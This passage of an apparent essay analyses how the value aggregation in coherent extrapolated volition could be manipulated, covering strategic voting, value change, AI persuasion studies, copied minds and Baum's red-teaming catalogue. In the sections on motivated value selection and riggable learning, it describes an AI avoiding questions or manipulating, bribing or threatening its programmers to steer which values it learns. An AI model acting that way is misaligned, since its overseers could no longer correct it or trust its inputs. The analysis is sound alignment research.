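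To prevent this, the AI would delete any worry about being checked and continue the extrapolation as if the person had never had it. It would also delete the contributors' thoughts about whether rejecting a result might get them a better one, so they consider only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

Suppose there are three possible laws. Under the first, people may own and hurt artificial people. Under the second, nobody may hurt artificial people, but they must serve humans. Under the third, artificial people have equal rights. The majority prefers the laws in that order. The contributors prefer them in reverse order but find only the first too horrible to allow. The fallback would choose equal rights, and the contributors would accept it.

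| Who thinks strategically | Majority chooses | Contributors' vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as Arbital proposes | Ownership | Reject | Equal rights |
| Only the majority | Service | Accept | Service |
| The majority and the contributors | Ownership or service | Reject | Equal rights |

In this example, the majority loses the compromise it could have had if its foresight is deleted. Deleting the contributors' foresight can instead help the majority. If most people sincerely wanted the service law, contributors who thought ahead would reject it to get equal rights, while contributors who did not would let it pass. The deletions therefore change who gets what, and people who expected to lose by them would have a reason to object.

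The AI may also be unable to make these deletions without altering something else about the person. An extrapolated person is supposed to know what the AI knows, including that the check exists. If the AI deletes only her worry, she can work out again that the check affects a result she cares about. To prevent this, the AI must hide the check from her or stop her from drawing an obvious conclusion. Both conflict with the aim of finding out what she would want if she knew more and thought better.

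Strategic and moral reasons can also rest on the same fact. One member of the majority may give up the ownership law because the contributors would reject it. Another may give it up because she does not want to live in a world that horrifies so many people. If the AI removes all knowledge of the contributors' horror, it removes her moral reason too, but to remove only purely strategic reasons, it must decide which those are. The distinction becomes harder to draw over a long extrapolation. The followers of two modelled religions might at first tolerate each other because neither side could win, and their grandchildren might come to value tolerance for its own sake. Deleting the original motive would then change the grandchildren's values too.

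The AI could perhaps remove an explicit plan to get past the check, since it would know when the plan arose and what followed from it. But Arbital's deletions apply only to thoughts about the check, so extrapolated people could still act strategically towards each other. Deleting their strategic thoughts about each other as well would make it hard for them to trade concessions, which is how Arbital expects a small group of animal-rights activists to protect animals. Asking each person separately how much she values each result would avoid the need for deletions, but the AI would then have to combine the answers by a rule of its own, and the extrapolated people would no longer decide together.

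### When people vote directly

Yudkowsky thought CEV, in which an AI interprets people's wishes, would gradually give way to direct voting as people became wise and knowledgeable enough for their decisions to match their volitions. A person's immediate decisions would carry some weight from the start, but the AI would override them if her future self would be horrified by the consequences.

At that point, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply in its original form. Extrapolated humanity could choose a strategyproof voting rule, but it would have the same ones to choose from as anyone else, with the same drawbacks. If it chose a rule that was not strategyproof, people's greater wisdom would make them better at finding false ballots that benefit them.

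Waiting until people's decisions match their volitions would not prevent tactical voting either. Yudkowsky argues that direct voting is a bad idea today because people often choose things they would not want if they understood them. But a well-informed tactical voter understands her choice. Eleven supporters of C who vote for B know what they are doing and would do it again after years of reflection.

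During the transition, the AI would have to decide how to count those eleven votes. If it counted them for C, the charter these voters like best, A would win with 45 votes, which is the result they most wanted to avoid. That correction would horrify them, so by Yudkowsky's test the AI should leave their decision alone. It would therefore record 46 votes for B, although only 35 people put B first.

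## Changing values before they are read

If an AI reads everyone's values accurately, nobody gains by lying about them. But a person can still shift the result by coming to hold the values she would otherwise have pretended to hold. The AI makes no mistake in following those values, because she really holds them by the time it reads them.

Suppose ten people disagree about how much an AI should protect nature, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine of them want 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The tenth, Nora, wants 6. An AI that adopts the mean chooses 4.2. If Nora makes herself want 10 before the AI reads her mind, the mean rises to 4.6, which is closer to the 6 she originally wanted.

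Whether this works depends on the rule, just as it does with lying. Take the inequality that defines strategyproofness, with *f* for the rule and *u* for how good its result is, and let *v* now stand for the values Nora starts with, *r* for values she might acquire and *w* for the values of the other nine. An accurate AI treats *r* exactly as it would treat a report of *r*, so by her original values she gains whenever

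*u*(*f*(*r*, *w*)) > *u*(*f*(*v*, *w*)).

A strategyproof rule never allows this. If the AI adopted the fifth-lowest ideal, a version of the median for ten people, it would choose 4 whether Nora wanted 6 or 10. Random dictatorship also gives her no reason to change, because if she did and the AI drew her name, it would choose 10 instead of 6.

Nora still has her new values after the count, whereas a lie would have done her no further harm. When the AI chose 4.2, the result was 1.8 points from her ideal. The result is now 4.6, which is 5.4 points from what she now wants.

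The other nine can respond by changing their own values. Suppose everyone who originally wanted more than 4 comes to want 10, and everyone else comes to want 0. Four people then want 10 and six want 0, so the AI chooses 4, and nobody acting alone could bring the result closer to what they originally wanted. The AI does almost what it would have done if nobody had changed, but people's actual values are now polarised, not just their ballots, and the average distance between a person's ideal and the result has risen from 1.6 points to 4.8.

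### Preferences that other people can see

Economists have long studied how people can gain from having different preferences, if others can see them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. The most convincing way to do this is to "make it true". If he values the house mainly for its short walk to work, he could move his business across town. But the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, so he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

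Schelling's buyer values a house at $20,000 and can get it for less without changing that valuation. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller knows he will refuse it and sells him the house for $16,000.

A similar bet probably wouldn't help Nora. If she bet a large sum that the AI would choose at least 6, she would have a new reason to want 6, but whoever took the bet would have an equal reason to want less. Schelling points out that such a contract usually just moves money from one person to another, and that it loses its force if the third party joins the negotiation. An AI that counts everyone's wishes automatically includes the third party. Nora would have to change what she values, which is the equivalent of moving the business.

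A person can lose less than the house buyer did by changing her values only slightly. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some degree of distortion benefits the player when others can see it. A slight distortion barely affects how well she plays, but it can noticeably change how others play against her.

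Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price in dollars equal to 12 minus the total number of units sold. If both maximise profit, each sells 4 units at $4 and earns $16. Now suppose the owner of one firm is so proud of its size that each sale is worth an extra 15 cents to him. He sells 4.1 units. If the rival still sold 4, the proud owner's profit would fall by one cent, to $15.99. But the rival knows about his pride and cuts back to 3.95 units, which raises the proud owner's profit to about $16.20.

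Nora is in a similar position. A small change in her values would hardly affect how she lives, but the AI would respond to all of it. Suppose she also lives by her ideal, and that by her original values her conduct and the AI's choice are each worse by the square of their distance from 6. If the two matter equally, she does best to make herself want about 6.2. If the AI's choice matters more than about 29 times as much as her conduct, she does best to make herself want 10. The decisions of a governing AI could easily matter that much.

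In the model of Heifetz and his co-authors, nobody chooses their preferences. Preferences that bring higher payoffs spread because the people who hold them have more children or more imitators. The result therefore shows that distorted preferences can bring higher payoffs, but not that people would adopt them deliberately. The advantage also depends on others being able to see those preferences. In work also published in 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that this advantage disappears when preferences are private, because a rival cannot respond to a preference he cannot see. An AI that reads minds would make preferences visible, and so give people a reason to change them, not just to lie about them as they might on a ballot.

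Reading values less accurately might not remove the reason to change them beforehand. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which distorted preferences survive even though others observe them with some error, and *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) adapts the method to imperfect observation.

Some of the preferences that benefit their holders are good ones. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that a person who is known to blush when she lies has a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Her honesty benefits both her and the people who deal with her. An AI's aggregation rule could similarly encourage good values, rather than extreme ones as the mean does, by giving more influence to people who hold them. Somebody would first have to decide which values are good.

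### Hardening one's convictions

Nora could also leave her ideal at 6 and care about it more. Coherent extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky first described it, gives more weight to wishes that people hold strongly. Suppose the AI takes a mean weighted by strength of feeling, and Nora comes to care four times as much as each of the others. The result is

(36 + 4 × 6) / 13 ≈ 4.6,

the same as if she had made herself want 10. This is an easier change to accept, because her old self and her new self want the same thing. She also has no reason to stop, since more weight always brings the result closer to 6 and never takes it past.

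Weighting ideals by strength also removes the median's protection. If Nora's ideal counts four times, the weights add up to 13, and the weighted median moves from 4 to 5. She can now pull both the mean and the median toward her ideal by becoming more passionate.

In Yudkowsky's account, wishes also count for more when they rest on a more settled philosophy. Someone with doubts could gain influence by avoiding books and people that might change her mind, or by joining a community where nobody questions the doctrine. It would be strange for CEV to encourage this, since its purpose is to find out what people would want after more thought. The AI could avoid the problem by measuring how settled a conviction is after extrapolation instead of before. Shutting out criticism would then help only if its effects survived a long period of imagined reflection.

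Yudkowsky also gives less weight to opposition that is muddled (inconsistent). A faction could therefore gain by confusing its opponents, which may be easier than converting them. Because he wanted blocking agreement to be easier than creating it, people who want to prevent something have the most to gain from hardening their convictions. If two sides harden against each other, each may block what the other wants. Schelling describes a similar stalemate between a buyer and a seller who bargain by post. Each sends a binding final offer before receiving the other's, and the offers are incompatible, so there is no sale.

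### Why people might not do it

Few people can decide to want something and then sincerely want it. People can immerse themselves in a movement or a faith and hope that its values take hold, but this is slow and uncertain. This difficulty protects the rule from manipulation only if it affects everyone about equally. Schelling imagines a society where some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Members can make final offers that others have to believe, so they get better bargains than everyone else. Disciplined movements that know how to reshape their members' values would have a similar advantage over people who merely hold opinions.

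People also have good reason to resist changing their values. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) observes that most sets of values would lead an agent to prevent any change to them, because it can pursue its goals only while it still has them. If Nora makes herself want 10, her future choices will aim for 10 rather than 6. Suppose the AI reads everyone again years later, when the other nine have come to average 6. The result would have been 6, exactly what Nora originally wanted, if she had not changed. Instead it is 6.4, and she will try to push it higher because she now wants 10.

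Extrapolation may also undo the change. If Nora still sees her desire for 10 as a trick to get closer to 6, the AI will recognise the trick, just as it recognised Fred's excuse for wanting to kill Steve. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified themselves, we would treat the regrets Fred would have after modifying himself much like the regrets he would have after learning where the diamond was. On this view, an AI could readily take account of changes that a person would want to make to herself, so if Nora would want to change back, the AI could count her as wanting 6.

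To succeed, she would have to change so thoroughly that she no longer wanted to change back. The result would still be better by her original values, because it would be closer to 6, but nobody would be left who cared about that. Some people would accept this, just as a person who gives her life for a cause expects the benefit to come after her death.

An AI could look into people's pasts and restore any values they had changed for strategic reasons, but motives are often mixed. Someone may join a church to please her husband's family and become a sincere believer ten years later. And if parents give their children extreme values to influence the AI, the children have no earlier values to restore. Heifetz and his co-authors point out that players in most games can gain by hiring delegates whose preferences differ from their own. Children raised for this purpose would be such delegates, and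 they, rather than their parents, would have to live with the values.

### Changing other people's values

Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that a person cannot gain by changing her own input. Under the fifth-lowest rule, Nora gains nothing by wanting 10. But if she persuades the two people who want 4 to want 6, the result rises from 4 to 5. Under random dictatorship, each person she persuades raises the chance that the AI will draw someone who agrees with her.

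Leaders already change people's values to strengthen their position in negotiations. Schelling describes union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 and want $2. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and even that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell the company that the members would not accept less. Governments stir up public opinion before international talks for the same purpose. An AI that read the members' minds would find real determination, because the officials had created it.

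States have stronger methods, such as propaganda and "re-education". Baum objects that these methods favour whoever has the most money, political control or willingness to use improper tactics, rather than whoever has the better arguments.

We cannot use the aggregate to judge which methods of changing values are acceptable. If a state re-educates a minority until its members approve of re-education, the AI will find that society approves. Baum suggests three other standards: whether an existing democratic process permits the method, whether it makes the later count of people's values more accurate or fair, and whether it is acceptable under an independent ethical theory. These standards can conflict. For example, a democratic majority could lawfully vote to make every school teach the majority's religion, which would be acceptable under Baum's first standard but wrong under most liberal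 theories.

### Persuasion by AI

Changing many people's minds used to require many preachers, teachers or campaigners. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how well language models can do it. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average when the model was trying to persuade them. Leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. One month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

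Suppose each of the other nine people in Nora's group had such a conversation and moved up by one point out of ten. The mean would rise from 4.2 to 5.1. If 40 per cent of the shift lasted, the mean would settle at about 4.6, so nine short conversations would raise it as much as changing Nora's own values would. Her opponents could use models to argue the other way, and the two efforts might cancel out. The greatest danger would come from someone who controlled the only model that most people talked to.

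Less powerful actors may also be able to use these tools. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the persuader send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Adapting the arguments to the individual never added more than one point, so a persuader doesn't need data on every citizen.

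Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Persuasion that works by informing people might have little effect on their extrapolated preferences, which are what they would want if they knew more. An AI working out those preferences would discard the false claims, and it would take account of the true ones whether or not a chatbot had mentioned them. But the experiments did not test how much of the shift in opinion would remain after the false claims were corrected, and upbringing or group loyalty may shape people's values more deeply than facts do.

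Persuading people to act can be quite different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment. In the other, they raised it by 19.7 points but increased support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

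Supplying information about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but was the least effective at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did.

An AI that inferred values from conduct could mistake a campaign that mobilised existing supporters for a large shift in what people wanted. The campaigner would not need to change anyone's values or ask anyone to pretend. An AI that read people's attitudes directly would detect a much smaller change. Still, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part, so the effects might be smaller for more demanding actions or outside an experiment. Neither study tried to change lifelong commitments, such as a religious faith.

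### When the AI shapes the values it learns

An AI that acts on people's values while still learning them may have a reason to influence those values. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection and illustrates it with a deliberately absurd case. An AI thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as one unit of value if producing it is right. Before acting, the AI can ask its programmers which is right, and it will believe their answer.

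| | The AI has no idea what they will answer | The AI knows they will answer "cake" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if it asks | 2 | 1 |
| Expected value if it doesn't ask | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the AI doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it thinks has a 50% chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5. When it can't predict the answer, asking has an expected value of 2, because it will do the right thing either way and gain 1 or 3 with equal probability. But if it knows the answer will be "cake", asking would commit it to an option worth only 1, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would want to be told that cake was right.

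Besides avoiding questions, a capable AI could manipulate the answers. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use leading questions and ambiguous words. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Manipulation would be especially easy for an AI that served many people, because if they disagreed enough, it could usually find someone who would give the answer it wanted.

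Armstrong's first remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For any set of values *u* and any action *a*,

expected probability that *u* is correct, after doing *a* = present probability that *u* is correct.

The AI in the right-hand column violates this condition, since asking would certainly raise the probability of "cake" from 50 to 100 per cent. An AI that met the condition would already believe that cake was right, because it knows what its programmers will say.

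The condition is still too weak. Suppose the AI can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. Without further advice, its expected utility is 1.5. If a reliable person is about to tell it that the harder option is the right one, its expected utility falls to 1, so it will try not to listen. The condition doesn't prevent this, because the remark would leave cake and death equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the AI might learn, though he says it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

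He also proposes making an AI indifferent to changes in its values. When its goal changes from *u* to *v*, the design adds the value the AI expected to achieve under *u* and subtracts the value it expects to achieve under *v*. The AI then has no reason to encourage or prevent the change. But it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values. The design also does not protect the AI from human manipulators, because the AI would have no reason of its own to stop a person from steering it towards one permitted goal instead of another.

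### Riggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account of when a learner can steer what it learns. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child would prefer the parent to recommend banking.

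| What the parents will say | What the child can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Get either answer by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Choose whom to ask, but the odds are even each time | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both will give the same answer, whatever it is | Only find out what the answer is | Uninfluenceable |

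A learning process is unriggable if no action changes what the learner expects to conclude on average. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions do not affect. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of making its own side win. Before the toss, the AI can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. Riggable learning is worse, because the AI may take an action that is sure to do worse by every goal it is considering, just to make it more likely to learn one of them.

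If such an AI chooses 4.2 for the ten people in the example, their ideals are a total of 16.4 points away from the result. An AI that tried to minimize that total could persuade everyone to want 4 and then choose 4, which would reduce the total to zero. People can also adapt their wishes in this way without an AI. Baum mentions earlier work on poor people who have adjusted to poverty by wanting less.

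The paper presents a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, but this only stops the learner from steering its own learning. Suppose an AI must follow the values that people hold on a certain date and can do nothing to affect those values beforehand. Its learning is uninfluenceable even if a government spends the preceding ten years re-educating its citizens. Preventing manipulation by people would require other measures, such as having the AI record people's values before anyone expected it to.

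### Advice and manipulation

An AI that talks to people could hardly follow a simple rule against changing what they want, since even a true statement can change someone's goals. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reviews attempts to separate good advice from manipulation and finds none that works for the kind of AI it considers.

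One proposal, which the essay attributes to Max Harms, is to penalise an AI for any difference between what a person wants and what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Harms regards this as a stopgap, because it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Another approach lets the AI inform people as long as it does not care what they end up wanting. The essay objects that a good teacher has to care whether her pupils understand, and that what people believe affects what they want.

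An AI could also learn which kinds of influence people consider acceptable, but these judgements can change too. An AI with a strong aim of its own might comply with every social norm at each moment and still gradually shift the norms until they allowed that aim.

The essay is more favourable to using ideal reflection as the standard. Under this standard, an AI gives advice if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions, and manipulates them if it moves them away from that. The essay's main concern is that nobody knows how to train the kind of AI it discusses to have this goal. The standard also has the same weakness as CEV. If the conclusions people reach depend on the values they start with, someone who changed those values beforehand would also change the standard.

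## Changing who is counted and who writes the rule

Someone who cannot change other people's values can try to outnumber them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an example in a 2010 story set in 2045. One group has built a superintelligence that will start following CEV in a week, with equal weight for every human. Its rival, Dr. Evil, cannot build his own in time, so he decides to scan his brain and store a trillion copies of it as software. He has room for only a few hundred, but the copies are nearly identical, so a trillion of them compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI counts identical copies as a single person, he gives each copy a slightly different experience before storing it. If there are eight billion other people, they would together have about 0.8 per cent of the total weight.

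Dr. Evil doesn't lie or change his values, so even an AI that read minds perfectly would find a trillion minds that want what he wants. The same thing could happen by accident. A scientist who had never heard of CEV might copy himself a trillion times to test a trillion hypotheses, intending to merge the copies afterwards, and the AI might take its count before they merged.

The scheme works only for goals that the copies share, such as imposing a religion or a law. If Dr. Evil wants to rule the world in person, each of his trillion copies will want to rule it too, making them his rivals.

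### Ways to discount the copies

An AI could give a mind less weight the more closely it resembles minds already counted. The trillion copies would then count for little more than one person. But people who agree are also alike in some ways. If the AI counted everyone who ranked the charters the same way as one voter, the 20 supporters of C would have as much weight as the 45 supporters of A, and people could gain influence by adopting unusual opinions. An AI that discounted only near-duplicates would avoid this, but Dr. Evil could let his copies live apart until they were different enough to count.

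The AI could instead weight people by how much experience they have had that nobody else shares. Suppose the eight billion people have lived an average of 30 years each, and each copy has had one minute of its own. The copies together would then hold less than 0.001 per cent of the weight. To match everyone else's combined weight, each copy would need about three months of separate life, which would take far more computing power than storing a file. This repair defeats the attack in the story, but it makes an 80-year-old count four times as much as a 20-year-old. Weighting minds by the computing power they will use in future would also give little weight to copies that hardly run, but it gives more influence to whoever can afford more computers.

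An earlier cut-off date would exclude the copies. But if the AI counted only people who were alive in 2000, it would leave out everyone under 45 in the story. It would also favour groups that had grown quickly before 2000, and anyone who objected to that could ask for 1900 instead, with no obvious place to stop. The choice of date also matters morally. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, there would be many more Indigenous people today, and an AI that followed everyone's values would probably care more about nonhuman life and future generations. An AI that counts only the living therefore preserves the influence that past killers gained, though Baum accepts that nobody can calculate how many more Indigenous people there would be, partly because imported diseases also killed many people.

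Counting everyone who could have existed would make actual population growth irrelevant. The AI would then need a definition of "human" that could be applied to any possible mind. A designer might define a human as any mind close enough to some typical one, but the choice of the typical mind would largely determine the result. If the AI chose that mind by averaging the people who exist, Dr. Evil's copies would dominate the average.

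A panel of moral philosophers could settle such questions, or the AI could extrapolate what the panel would decide, but somebody would still have to choose the panel.

None of these repairs shows that the copies should count for less. If they are conscious people with lives ahead of them, ignoring them might be as wrong as ignoring anyone else. But the people who existed before the copying could reasonably reply that Dr. Evil had no right to create a majority against them.

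### Voting rules that make extra votes useless

Online polls face a simpler version of this problem, because one person can open many accounts. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting more than one vote. In 2008 Vincent Conitzer identified every rule that has this property, treats all voters and options alike, and never leaves anyone worse off for having voted. Even though these rules may use chance, they hardly respond to what voters want.

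The case of two options, X and Y, shows why. Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the probability that X wins when *x* people vote for it and *y* vote for Y. If X already has at least one vote, another must not raise *p*, or a supporter would gain by voting twice. Nor may it lower *p*, or an honest supporter would do better to stay at home. So

*p*(*x* + 1, *y*) = *p*(*x*, *y*) whenever *x* is at least 1.

The same argument applies to votes for Y. Any contest with at least one vote on each side must therefore have the same odds as a contest of one against one. Since the rule treats X and Y alike, each must win with probability one half, even if the vote is a billion to one.

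Conitzer proved that with more options, every such rule is a mixture of two procedures. One ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. The other draws two options at random and adopts the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree. In the charter election, the hundred voters disagree about every pair, so the ballots have no effect and each charter wins with probability one third.

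Such a rule would give Dr. Evil no reason to copy himself, but on any question with two answers, it would give him alone an even chance of getting his way against the rest of humanity.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. Also in 2008, Liad Wagman and Conitzer studied two-option votes in which each additional vote costs something. The best false-name-proof rule then picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The rule does much worse if a group, such as a state or a party, can share the cost of extra votes. Dr. Evil's compression trick is dangerous because it makes each extra copy almost free.

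Elections avoid the problem of fake accounts by checking identities. Identity checks would not settle Dr. Evil's case, because an official could tell the copies apart and still not know whether to give each one a vote.

### Baum's catalogue

Adding voters is one of many ways to manipulate an aggregate. Baum calls his 2024 study red teaming, which means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. He sorts the attacks by which of the three design choices they affect, and by whether they change the design of the system or what the finished system finds when it measures people's values. His main examples are these:

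| | Changing the design | Changing what the system finds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell has no entry because Baum treats tampering with the tally as a change to the design.

Loaded questions can be obvious. Baum's summary of the study shows a ballot from Nazi Germany's 1938 referendum on the annexation of Austria, with a much larger circle for "yes" than for "no". An AI's designers could do something similar by using emotive wording or leaving out answers they dislike.

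Gerrymandering means drawing voting districts to favour one side. Suppose nine people vote in three districts of three, and five prefer A to B. If three supporters of A share a district and the other two live in separate ones, B wins two of the three districts with four votes out of nine. An AI that first worked out the values of each country or religion and then combined them could be manipulated in the same way.

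People with no official role can also change the design, by hacking the system or by deceiving or pressuring the engineers. Others can keep their opponents from taking part without changing the design. Baum lists violence against Black voters in the United States, false information about election dates, and employers who refuse workers time off to vote. Governments have also used fertility policy and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations.

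Killing opponents can change the outcome just as copying supporters can. In the charter election, B would win with either eleven more supporters of B or eleven fewer supporters of A. Baum imagines two countries, one of which invests in AI and the other in weapons. The first builds a superintelligence and, for ethical reasons, has it follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the second country's values. The attacker might also miscalculate. Countries planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker too.

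The designers could remove this reward for killing by fixing the list of people before an attack and still counting anyone on it who later died. A public list would also exclude Dr. Evil's copies if the designers closed it before he made them. But the list, like a snapshot of people's minds, would still reward early action and leave out people born later.

Baum points out that if AI systems had standing, copying software onto new hardware might be enough to create voters, with no need to scan a brain. The copies would share any security flaw, so a single attack could change the values of millions of voters. He suggests that this vulnerability might be a reason to deny AI systems standing.

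Baum's historical cases are good evidence that people go to extremes to control elections and populations, but they are weaker evidence about AI because few AI systems follow society's aggregate values, and researchers built most of those as experiments. States that committed genocide also had other motives. Baum expects that states would not kill large numbers of people to influence ordinary AI systems.

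### Judging manipulation by the aggregate

Baum counts the women's suffrage movement, which changed who had a vote, as a good manipulation. He argues that, as with re-education, the aggregate cannot be used to distinguish good manipulations from bad ones. In the example of the two countries, the survivors might unanimously approve of the massacre.

One reply is to ask the people who were there before the attack. If the first country had 60 million people and the second 40 million, a vote beforehand would have gone 60 to 40 against the attack. But if the second country had been larger, the majority would have approved it. A majority vote of the earlier population therefore does not protect a minority.

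Requiring everyone's consent would protect the minority, since no one is likely to agree to her own death. It would also have stopped women's suffrage, because some men opposed it. A more careful rule might let people veto their own removal but not the inclusion of others. That rule gives the right answer in both cases, but it would let Dr. Evil add his trillion copies. Each fix relies on a moral judgement about who deserves to be counted, which supports Baum's argument.

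Baum's own standards also need this outside support. He observes that if only living adults have standing, killing people makes the count neither more nor less fair, because the dead no longer have values to count. Killing would still be wrong under the laws of most countries and most ethical theories. In a dictatorship whose laws did not come from any vote, it would be wrong only under an ethical theory.

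The argument has less practical force than it may seem to. Designers can forbid murder and vote-rigging without a complete theory of ethics, since nearly all theories agree about those. They need one for disputed cases, such as religious schooling, campaign spending or the standing of copied minds, where the choice of theory could decide the outcome.

Baum also considers abandoning the aggregate. An AI could maximise the quality of people's experiences, or it could make that its priority and follow society's values where doing so would reduce that quality only slightly. Neither design would end manipulation. If an AI maximised happiness, for example, Dr. Evil could fill his computers with minds that could be enormously happy, but only in a world arranged to his taste.

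### Does counting everyone remove the motive to fight?

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that counted everyone would leave people with nothing to fight over. His argument begins with Dennis, a man who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks third parties what an AI's programmers should do about people like Dennis, and deletes each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Because advisers cannot ask for the world themselves, they have no reason to want Dennis to get it.

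He applies the same test to enemies. Suppose the programmers were religious terrorists who sincerely feared making a mistake. An outsider could not persuade them to adopt his values, but he could advise them to consider what they would want if they knew more, and to include the rest of humanity. They would want him to follow similar advice if he were building the AI. Each side expects reflection to prove it right, so both can accept the procedure while still disagreeing about the answer. Arbital compares the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it.

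This works only for people who think they might be wrong. Yudkowsky sets aside projects whose leaders simply want power, and says he doesn't know whether the remaining ones would have anything to fight over. If all human values converged after enough reflection, it would not matter who built the AI. A reader's reply to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that they would converge.

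People could also agree to combine everyone's values and still fight over the weights. A reply published under Arbital's page lists some of the positions they might take:

- equal weight for every living person;
- equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate;
- weight in proportion to present influence, which would suit the rich;
- equal weight for everyone who has ever lived;
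- weight for future generations, which would suit people with many children.

Arbital had defended giving every living person equal weight as the obvious option for people to agree on without negotiating. The reply doubts that any option on the list is obvious enough to stop supporters of the others from objecting. It adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. It argues that if the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural course is to give each person enough influence that she has no reason to break the agreement.

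A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a powerful group values a future run on its own values at 1, a future run on everyone's values at *h*, and a ruined world at 0. If fighting gives the group a probability *q* of getting its way and otherwise ruins the world, it does better to fight when

*q* > *h*.

A group with *h* at 0.9 would be almost as happy with humanity's values as with its own, so it should fight only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning. A group of fanatics with *h* at 0.01 should fight even for a 2 per cent chance. Equal weights give 10,000 people at an AI company only one part in 800,000 of the total, but that matters little to them if they want roughly what everyone else wants.

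Material wealth may help. If a superintelligence made everyone rich, most people could live as they liked, and *h* would be high for anyone who wanted only a good life. The reply under Arbital's page accepts this but points out that many people also care about how the rest of the world is run. Their wishes for the world are likely to conflict however much wealth there is.

The same dispute came up again in the discussion under *Moral Alignment*, an essay that proposes aligning AI with all sentient beings, not just humans. One participant argued that CEV counts humans because they are the ones who have to cooperate to get the AI built, and that animals must rely on humans who care about them. Another replied that a bargain based on power would not give humans equal weight either, because heads of state and the staff of AI companies would get far more than anyone else. The first answered that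 equal weights are simple enough to agree on and check, and that avoiding a fight for world domination matters much more than the exact shares.

A simple rule is easier to police than a negotiated list of privileges, but few international bodies give every human an equal vote, and powerful states have rarely accepted less influence than they could take. If groups are counted because they can obstruct the project, excluded groups have a reason to acquire that ability. Part of Arbital's case for leaving out the dead is that they cannot withdraw their support or complain.

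### Vetoes and judges as targets

Even if everyone accepted equal weights, proposals for checking the result would give some people extra power. Arbital's three-stage check, for example, gives the project's contributors a veto. Bribing a contributor would achieve little, because the AI consults what she would want on reflection. A manipulator would gain more by changing who is on the list of contributors.

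Arbital suggests weighting people by their contribution, which could be measured in three ways: how much a person did, how much she could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much she did compared with what she could have done. Suppose a billionaire gives 1 billion of his 100 billion dollars, and an engineer donates half her working time, worth 50,000 dollars. He counts 20,000 times as much as she does if the measure is the amount given, but she counts 50 times as much as he does if it is the share of what each could have given. Investors, governments and staff would all have reason to lobby for the measure that favored them, and rich outsiders could donate before the count in order to be included.

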